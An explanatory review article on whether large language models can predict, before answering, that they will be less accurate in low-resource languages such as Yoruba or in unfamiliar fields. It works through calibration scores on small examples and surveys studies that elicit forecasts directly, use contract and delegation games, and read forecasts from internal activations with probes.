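# Can AI models predict, before answering, that they will do worse in an unfamiliar language, dialect or specialist field?

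## What it means to forecast one's own accuracy, and how the forecast is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. How often they answer correctly depends on the language, dialect and subject of the question. A model can also estimate the chance that its answer will be right, and researchers can extract such an estimate from its inner workings. The estimate should fall when the model is less accurate in an unfamiliar language or field.

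A model might be asked "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" once in English and once in Yoruba. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but it is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training. If the model answers 80% of such questions correctly in English and 50% in Yoruba, a useful forecast would be near 80% for the English questions and near 50% for the Yoruba ones. It would also come before the model had written any of its answer, early enough for the surrounding software to pass the Yoruba question to a stronger model or to a person. A forecast of 80% in both languages would be harmful because it would make the Yoruba answers seem more reliable than they are.

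AI models do score lower in some languages than in English. An earlier edition of *Multilingual support*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists scores on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, reached 89.8% of its English score in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. The weakest model in the table reached 52.7% of its English score in Yoruba.

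### Before or after the answer, for one question or for many

A pre-answer forecast estimates, from the question alone, the chance that the model will answer correctly. Post-answer confidence estimates the chance that an answer is correct once the model has chosen or written it. It may be a percentage the model states or the probability it assigned to the option it picked.

A pre-answer forecast and post-answer confidence estimate different quantities, as *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The forecast estimates the success rate over such attempts, so if eight in ten succeed, the right forecast is 80%. Post-answer confidence concerns one finished answer, which is either right or wrong, and it can draw on the reasoning that led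 to that answer. A forecast of 80% can therefore be consistent with a later confidence of 10%, since the model may have detected signs that this particular attempt went badly.

Results for estimates made before answering do not carry over to estimates made afterwards. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked two commercial and five open models for a percentage confidence before and after solving the same problems. The later estimate was better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest margin, with the largest gap in mathematics. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when ChatGPT guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted. After a short practice round, it predicted that it would get 13.2 right on average. After the main round, it estimated that it had got 16.1 right, compared with an actual average of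 12.5.

ChatGPT's predicted total is a group-level forecast, an estimate of average accuracy over a set of questions. The set can be as large as a whole language, dialect or field, or it can be small. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models read ten questions and estimate how many they could answer, and collected the answers in a separate prompt. An item-level forecast concerns a single question. Averaging item-level forecasts gives a group-level one, and errors in opposite directions cancel, but a group average doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. A group-level forecast could be enough for a hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot in Yoruba, but software that picks out individual questions for a human to check needs item-level forecasts.

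### The problem of hidden reasoning

Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they reply. When asked how likely it is to solve a problem, such a model can solve the problem in those steps, check the result, and then report a percentage. The percentage is worded as a forecast, but it is the model's confidence in an answer it has already worked out.

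Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model was overconfident before it tried a coding task. They set the reasoning allowance to zero so that models could not solve the task before forecasting, and they consider this a significant limitation of those experiments. For models with reasoning switched on, they used long software-repair tasks, which take many rounds of tool use and which no model can complete through reasoning alone.

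Many leading models no longer let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and several others reject any request to do so, and the interface returns at most a summary of the reasoning. An outside researcher therefore cannot check whether a model worked out its answer before forecasting its accuracy. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that an instruction to answer without deliberating failed to stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, in its Japanese developer documentation, describes a similar restriction for the older Gemini 3 Pro.

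Researchers can still get a forecast from a reasoning model before it works out an answer. Anthropic's interface reports how many reasoning tokens (word fragments) a reply used, and if the count is zero, the model did not base its percentage on a hidden solution. Keeping only those replies would skew the sample, though, because models tend to skip reasoning on easy questions. Finlay and colleagues instead trained models to write their forecast first and reason afterwards. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read its internal state at the end of the question. Without a safeguard like these, it is safest to treat a reasoning model's percentage as an estimate made after answering.

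Reasoning also makes one common measure of post-answer confidence less informative. When a model answers without reasoning first, the probability it assigns to its chosen option gives some indication of how close the alternatives came. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes that probability as heavily saturated (close to 1) in reasoning models, because the uncertainty is spread across the reasoning before the answer.

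### Three scores, worked on ten questions

Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of answering each of five questions correctly and gets three right, then forecasts a 50% chance for each of five others and gets two right. Researchers usually score such forecasts in three ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. It sorts the forecasts into bins of similar value, takes the distance between average forecast and share correct in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

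ECE = Σ (questions in bin ÷ all questions) × |share correct in bin − average forecast in bin|

The 90% bin is off by 30 points and the 50% bin by 10. Each bin holds half of the questions, so the ECE is the average of the two errors, 0.20, where a perfect score is 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. For example, a model might forecast 90% on five questions and get three right, then forecast 50% on another five. The three right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, the two wrong ones add 0.81 each, and the five answers at 50% add 0.25 each, right or wrong. The total is 2.90, or 0.29 per question.

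The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is the ability to give higher forecasts to questions answered correctly than to those answered incorrectly. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. The ten questions give 25 such pairs. The right answer has the higher forecast in 9 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 4, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 25 = 0.60. Random guessing would be expected to score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

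A forecaster that predicts 50% every time does better on two of the three scores, because half of the ten answers were right, but its forecasts don't help identify the wrong ones.

| Forecasts on the ten questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This happens in practice. One of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues compared elicits a forecast before the model answers. On mathematics problems, it reached an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508. The model solved 82.8% of the problems, and forecasting 82.8% for every problem would have produced almost exactly the method's Brier score of 0.143.

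A model can also misjudge its overall score yet still tend to rate its right answers above its wrong ones. In Cash and colleagues' sketch game, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10 correct guesses out of 20 and got about one. Its ratings after each guess still had an AUROC of 0.74, though this is a rough estimate because so few guesses were correct. Psychologists use "absolute accuracy" for what machine-learning researchers call calibration, and "relative accuracy" for discrimination.

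Comparing Brier scores between two languages requires care, because the score gets worse when outcomes are harder to predict. A forecaster that always states the true success rate scores 0.16 in a language where accuracy is 80% and 0.25 in one where it is 50%.

### Competence drop and forecast drop

Comparing two differences shows whether a forecast falls along with accuracy, which none of the three scores measures directly. The competence drop is accuracy in the familiar domain minus accuracy in the shifted domain (the less familiar language, dialect or field). The forecast drop is the average forecast in the familiar domain minus the average forecast in the shifted domain.

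Suppose two models, A and B, both fall from 80% accuracy in English to 50% in Yoruba, a competence drop of 30 points. Model A's average forecast falls from 85% to 78%, and model B's falls from 90% to 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, English → Yoruba | 80% → 50% | 80% → 50% |
| Average forecast, English → Yoruba | 85% → 78% | 90% → 60% |
| Forecast drop | 7 points | 30 points |
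| Overconfidence in English | 5 points | 10 points |
| Overconfidence in Yoruba | 28 points | 10 points |

Model A forecasts a drop of 7 points, but its accuracy falls by 30. The 23-point difference equals the growth in its overconfidence, from 5 points in English to 28 in Yoruba, and these two quantities are always equal. Model B is overconfident by 10 points in both languages but predicts the drop exactly, so subtracting 10 points from every forecast would make both of its averages correct. No single correction would do this for model A, because subtracting the 5 points needed in English would leave its Yoruba forecasts 23 points too high.

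An ordinary test would still favour model A. If 5% of the questions are in Yoruba and the rest in English, model A's average forecast across all questions exceeds its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 10 for model B. Model A's failure in Yoruba barely affects the overall gap because so few of the questions are in Yoruba.

A model can discriminate well within each language and still misjudge how far its accuracy drops between them. Suppose model A forecasts 90% for every question it will get right, in either language, and for the others 65% in English and 66% in Yoruba. Its average forecasts are then 85% and 78%, as in the table, and its AUROC is a perfect 1 in both languages. It still misses 23 points of the drop, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and 66% is far too high for a question the model is certain to fail. Conversely, a model that forecasts 80% for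 every English question and 50% for every Yoruba question predicts the drop exactly, with an AUROC of 0.5 within each language. Pooling equal numbers of questions from both languages would raise its AUROC to 0.66. That increase could be mistaken for an ability to tell hard questions from easy ones, but it comes entirely from telling Yoruba from English.

The closest published counterpart to these two differences uses confidence measured after answering. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models adapted to return a probability for each of several options, on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0, while AUROC fell only from 0.895 to 0.853. Confidence still ranked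 correct answers above wrong ones well, but it reflected only part of the drop in accuracy. A confidence cut-off that kept accepted answers 95% accurate in English kept them only 90% accurate in Tamil, doubling the error rate.

Other studies that measured confidence after the answer had mixed results. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that Jais, one of two models tested, had an average confidence near 61% in both languages although it was less accurate in Arabic. The questions differed between the two languages, so some of that accuracy gap may reflect harder Arabic questions. *Zuse* (2026), on a decision model for European languages, found that the difference between confidence and accuracy barely varied between languages and varied more between tasks. Half of that evidence comes from sorting texts by topic, a task on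 which Du and colleagues found that accuracy was steady across languages, so there may have been little drop in accuracy for confidence to reflect.

Comparing the same items in every language removes differences in difficulty, but the result still depends on the translation. On a reading test in Tamil, Du and colleagues measured a competence drop of 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with a language model's translations of the same items.

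### What makes a domain shifted

A domain is shifted relative to the material on which the model learned, or to the questions that researchers used to train or test its forecast. The same language can therefore be familiar to one model and foreign to another. In the tests by Du and colleagues, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group, with losses of 15.0 and 3.0 points. A domain can also be shifted for the forecast but not for the model, for instance when researchers fit the forecast to English questions and then apply it to another language that the model handles well.

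Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe a large capability gap between a small number of dominant languages and many of the rest. Scarce training text plausibly makes several steps harder. A model that has seen few Yoruba sentences has had less practice in working out what a Yoruba question means, connecting it to facts it learned mainly in English, and wording the reply. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) attributes the lower success in such languages to weaker internal representations, and found that adding translations fixed some errors of understanding but sometimes made correct answers wrong. Errors of understanding are a particular problem for forecasting, because a model that misreads a question also bases its forecast on the misreading, and so may estimate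 its chance of answering a different question correctly.

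## Asking a model for its chance of success before it tries

The simplest way to get a pre-answer forecast is to ask for one. Researchers show a model a task, tell it not to solve the task yet, and ask for the percentage chance that it would succeed. In a separate conversation, they give it the same task without mentioning forecasts and grade its attempt. They repeat this with many tasks and score the forecasts against the results for calibration and discrimination. The conversations have to be separate because everything earlier in a conversation can influence a model's answer, so a forecast of 30% could affect the attempt that follows.

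The method works on any chatbot, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret. But a plausible percentage can reflect how hard such questions usually are rather than the model's own abilities. Such a forecast may still be accurate within one language, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Translating the question into Yoruba is unlikely to lower it, however, even if the model does worse in Yoruba, because the translated question is no harder for a fluent reader.

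### A percentage for each of 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. They tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5. They turned reasoning off and required each model to reply with only a percentage, so the models made their forecasts before attempting the tasks.

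Every model solved fewer tasks than it predicted. Most still tended to give higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve, with AUROCs above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These scores were similar to those from Cash and colleagues' trivia and sketch tests, in which models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

More capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests of ability, including BigCodeBench itself. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC appeared to rise, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Claude trend is weak evidence that forecasts will keep improving,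 because it covers only a handful of models from one company.

All the tasks ask for Python code, so this experiment has no shifted domain and cannot show whether forecasts fall along with accuracy.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one after another. The model earned one dollar for correct code and lost one dollar for incorrect code. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, again with reasoning turned off. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

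The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. The researchers used every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives 2⁹ = 512 trials. Half of all offers were unsolvable, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, the same as declining everything. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and average $4.50 per trial. Because the pools leave out tasks of middling difficulty, good offers are probably easier to tell from bad ones here than in ordinary work.

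Some models learned to earn more over successive contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separated tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, did not improve. GPT-4.1 became slightly better at separating them but went on accepting nearly as many tasks, and its profit stayed near zero. By the ninth contract, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were earning much more than at the start, with only slight gains in AUROC.

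Profit can rise in this way because a model may have a useful ranking of tasks and still set its bar for acceptance too low. Suppose a model receives 100 offers, half of them solvable, and forms the same forecasts in both rows of this table:

| Offers accepted | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 50 | 46 | $4 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | $14 |

The AUROC is the same in both rows, and the extra ten dollars come from declining more of the offers with the lowest forecasts. A model with random forecasts would gain nothing by declining more offers, since half of those it accepted would still fail.

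The models remained overconfident after gaining experience. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, even though half the tasks were unsolvable. Acceptance rates fell much further than forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, because the models declined offers that looked profitable given their own forecasts.

The researchers also found that each model used a fairly consistent cut-off, accepting offers when its forecast chance of success was above a certain level and declining them when it was below. They take this as evidence that the forecasts guide the decisions and that inflated forecasts cause the bad ones. The format weakens this evidence somewhat, because each model wrote its forecast immediately before its decision in the same reply and may simply have kept the two consistent.

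### Forecasts for longer software repairs

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models, four of them with reasoning switched on, could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or Python code. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The first estimate is close to a pre-answer forecast, but the model had already made one tool call. The model gave a last estimate after submitting its work, which measures post-answer confidence.

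For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

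A later paper, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the same model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. It could think about a possible fix but could not change or run anything to test it. Another copy later reviewed the finished repair and gave its own estimate.

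| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The earlier estimates were slightly better at separating successes from failures in all three models, although they drew on less information. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for Claude's pre-answer AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so its estimates may be no better than guessing. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so very few tasks could have received a low one.

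Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before it tried, because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. A copy of the model then reviewed the finished code and raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. Both experiments used only software engineering tasks, so neither tests what happens when the domain changes.

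### Asking about effort and ability

Asking models for their "confidence" may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied appraisal theory from psychology, which breaks a person's evaluation of a situation into several components. They tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, from coding to understanding people. Each model rated, from 1 to 10, how much effort it had spent, how well it had understood the task, how able it was to solve it and how confident it was. It also rated how pleasant the task was, how the task affected its self-esteem and whether it served the model's goals. The researchers treat these ratings only as possible predictors of failure and take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

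In the main experiment, models gave their ratings after answering, so the results concern confidence after an attempt rather than before it. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as ratings of confidence. Replacing confidence with the best single rating raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on model type and task difficulty. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

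The rating that best predicted success depended on the kind of thinking a task required. Effort was most often the best predictor for tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability did better when the task was mainly to recall a fact, perhaps because a model can produce a wrong date with as little effort as a right one. Sorting the tasks by subject showed no such clear pattern. On the harder tasks, for instance, confidence was most often the best predictor in coding, mathematics and multilingual reasoning.

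In a smaller experiment, each of six models first rated the task and then, in the same reply, either answered or abstained. To score the ratings, Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the questions from highest to lowest rated and measured accuracy on the top-rated ones, averaging over every possible cut-off. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a row because the models differ in accuracy.

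| Model | Confidence | Effort | Ability | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.494 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.573 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.648 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.503 |

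When the models gave their ratings before answering, confidence predicted success better than effort in four of the six, so effort's advantage over confidence is mainly limited to ratings given after answering. Averaging the three ratings gave the best score in four models. At least one of the six, the reasoning version of Qwen 3, could have worked out its answer before writing its rating, so its ratings may not be true forecasts.

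Asking about effort still changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% if it first rated its confidence and 39.4% if it first rated the effort needed. Gemini 3 Flash's effort ratings separated easy questions from hard ones fairly well, but it almost never abstained, so its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

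This is the only experiment described so far that includes a multilingual category. That category mixes different tasks and does not repeat the same questions in two languages, so it does not show how much a model's forecast drops when the language is unfamiliar.

### Rankings and choices in place of percentages

A model can also predict its performance by ranking questions by difficulty. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave 15 models groups of four exam questions from ten subjects, including abstract algebra, geography and international law. Each model ranked the four from easiest to hardest for itself. The researchers then asked it each question separately. They counted questions it answered correctly as easier than those it answered incorrectly, and broke ties by the length of its response.

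Large models put about 70% of pairs of questions in the right order and small models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models averaged 68.3% and comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). Reasoning did not improve the ranking, which is surprising because a reasoning model could have tried all four questions first.

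These figures are hard to read as forecasts of accuracy because ties are broken by response length. With accuracy at 80% to 88%, most pairs consist of two correct answers. If errors are independent, length decides the order in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs, so the test mostly measures whether a model can predict how much it will write. The test also mixes subjects within each group and does not report forecasts by subject, so it cannot show whether a model can predict that it will do worse in law than in geography.

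In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports altogether. His Delegate Game, modelled on tests in which animals may skip a trial when they are unsure, has two phases:

1. The model sees 50 questions with its own answers and learns which of them a simulated teammate got right. This tells it how good the teammate is.
2. For each new question, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

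A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should hand those over and keep the rest. Ackerman compared the model's choices to hand over or keep questions with its answers to the same questions in an earlier test. He used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for other influences, in this case visible signs of difficulty such as a question's length and topic. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

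Across 17 models and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the correlation between choices and correctness never exceeded about 0.3. When Ackerman instead compared the choices with how undecided the model had been between the options in the earlier test, the highest correlation was close to 0.5. The choices therefore reflected the model's own uncertainty, but only weakly. Newer models generally did better.

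Visible signs of difficulty often mattered as much or more, but nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted a model's choices predicted them in the wrong direction. For example, several models handed over questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model to make its team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the general-knowledge ones.

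How readily a model hands over questions is separate from how well it chooses which ones to hand over. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed over too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many. As with the paid contracts, a model can do poorly because it sets the wrong threshold for keeping a question, or because it misjudges which questions it is more likely to get right.

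The main version of the game doesn't strictly test prediction before answering, because the model replies with either an answer or the letter for "teammate", so it chooses whether to answer and what to answer in the same step. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which some of the models first chose whether to answer, and saw the question again only if they chose to. These choices are yes-or-no forecasts made before answering. Their correlations with earlier indecision were weaker but generally remained. The game doesn't test a change of language or dialect, and models did about equally well on factual and reasoning questions.

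Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right. Their stated confidence followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than their choices in the game did, and followed the model's own indecision less closely. This is a reason for caution about stated percentages in an unfamiliar language, dialect or field, where a question may look no harder than usual.

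### How wording changes the forecast

The scale a model is given affects the confidence it reports. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when six models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, three values made up between 78% and 92% of the replies. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers more efficiently. If a model nearly always replies with 85, 90 or 95, it can't easily show a moderate drop in confidence between languages on any one question.

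The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the stability of stated confidence on four sets of factual questions. The score was 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. Stated confidence was less stable in models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) than in larger ones. Most research on stated confidence collects it after the answer, so it is safest to assume that both findings apply to confidence stated after answering.

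Kaddour and colleagues tested a larger change of wording, also after the answer. They told the reviewing copy to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the repair was correct. This cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT's estimates fell by about as much on working repairs (11 points) as on faulty ones (12 points), so the new wording did little to separate the two. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01. Lowering every forecast equally would also not change how far forecasts drop from English to Yoruba. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working repairs and 16 on faulty ones, which is more useful but could be due to chance.

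Warnings before the attempt have not removed overconfidence. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In the second, they described some contracts as very challenging and told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Every model was overconfident in both experiments. The researchers did not run the same tasks without the warnings, so the warnings may still have lowered the forecasts.

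### Harder tasks, weaker models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, come closest to measuring a forecast drop. They tested three models from 2026, including GLM-5.2, a leading model with public weights. The other two were small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for work at a computer's command line. Each model read a description of a command-line task and stated its chance of completing it. The researchers compared the average of five forecasts per task with the success rate over 32 attempts. These are pre-answer forecasts because the models had no access to the computer while forecasting, so they could not complete the task in hidden reasoning.

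Suvarna and colleagues used two sets of tasks, the second harder than the first. The forecast drop in this table is the drop in competence minus the increase in overconfidence. It is approximate because they report overconfidence in whole points.

| Model | Success rate, easier → harder set | Overconfidence, easier → harder set | Competence drop | Forecast drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% → 62.3% | 13 → 15 points | 10.5 points | about 8.5 points |
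| Tmax-9B | 55.1% → 31.5% | 22 → 24 points | 23.6 points | about 21.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% → 21.6% | 38 → 41 points | 20.4 points | about 17.5 points |

All three models were overconfident, but when tasks became harder, their forecasts fell by most of the drop in their success rates. This suggests that a model can predict that its average success rate will be lower on a group of harder tasks.

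The same forecasts are much less accurate at showing differences between models. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average forecast was only about 6 points higher. Further training made Tmax-9B 13 points better than Qwen3.5-9B, but its average forecast was about 3 points lower. On one task from the harder set, which involved login tokens for a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

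These forecasts tracked the difficulty of the task far more closely than the ability of the model making them. The harder set contains different tasks, and a model can presumably tell from their descriptions that they are harder. Translating a question from English into Yoruba keeps its subject matter the same but makes the model weaker, so it resembles the comparison between GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B. A model might still lower its forecast because it recognises Yoruba as a language in which it does badly, but command-line tasks don't test this.

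## Reading the forecast from a model's internal activity before the first word

A model processes the whole question before it begins its reply. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each list can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the last token's list is the first to reflect the entire question. For a small model examined in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last token gives 29 lists of 2,048 numbers per question. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to turn such numbers into a forecast.

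The model has written nothing at this point, not even hidden reasoning, so the result counts as a forecast made before answering. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give to users of their commercial models.

### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answered each question in the trivia collection TriviaQA 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the correct forecast for that question was 67%. The researchers added a small component that outputs a probability at the question's last token. They trained it together with the rest of the model, whereas most later probes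 leave the model unchanged.

The table gives AUROC and then the Brier score (lower is better). Neither version trained on the word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
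| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still ranked other kinds of questions better than chance, but its percentages were often far off and mostly too low. It ranked questions better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse. It gave low forecasts to nearly everything on LAMBADA, where its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Forecasts that low could only score so badly if the model got many of the passages right.

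A trained forecast can therefore fall in a new domain even when the model is still competent there, perhaps because the questions look unlike those the forecast was trained on. Wider training fixed the problem on LAMBADA. On the word problems, it improved both scores, but the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high.

### How to build a question-only probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much simpler probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

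1. Run a question through the model and save the activations at its last token.
2. Let the model answer, and label the question "right" or "wrong".
3. Do this for thousands of questions, then average the activations separately for the two groups.
4. Take the direction from the "wrong" average to the "right" average. This direction is the probe. Build one at various layers and keep the layer that separates the groups best.
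5. Score new questions by how far they lie along the direction, and compute the AUROC, first on unused trivia questions and then on other datasets.

In symbols, if μ_right and μ_wrong are the two averages, m is the point halfway between them and h is the activations for a new question:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w ÷ ‖w‖

The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a model had two activations per token, with a "right" average of (4, 1) and a "wrong" average of (1, 5). Then w is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question at (4.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (2, −1), so its score is (2 × 3 + (−1) × (−4)) ÷ 5 = 2. The "right" average scores 2.5 and the "wrong" average −2.5. The new question's score is close to the "right" average, so it resembles the questions the model got right.

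This score ranks questions but isn't a probability. Many other studies use logistic regression, which fits the weights w and a constant b to the labels and gives a probability directly: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The probe usually worked best on a layer between the middle and the end of the network. About 160 graded trivia questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540.

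### From trivia to cities, birthdays and medals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each probe on trivia and tested it on five other question sets. They compared it with two other forecasts made before the model answered. For one, the model stated a percentage. The other came from an assessor, a separate model given only the text of the question and trained to predict whether the language model will succeed. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

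| Test questions | Probe | Stated percentage | Text-only assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

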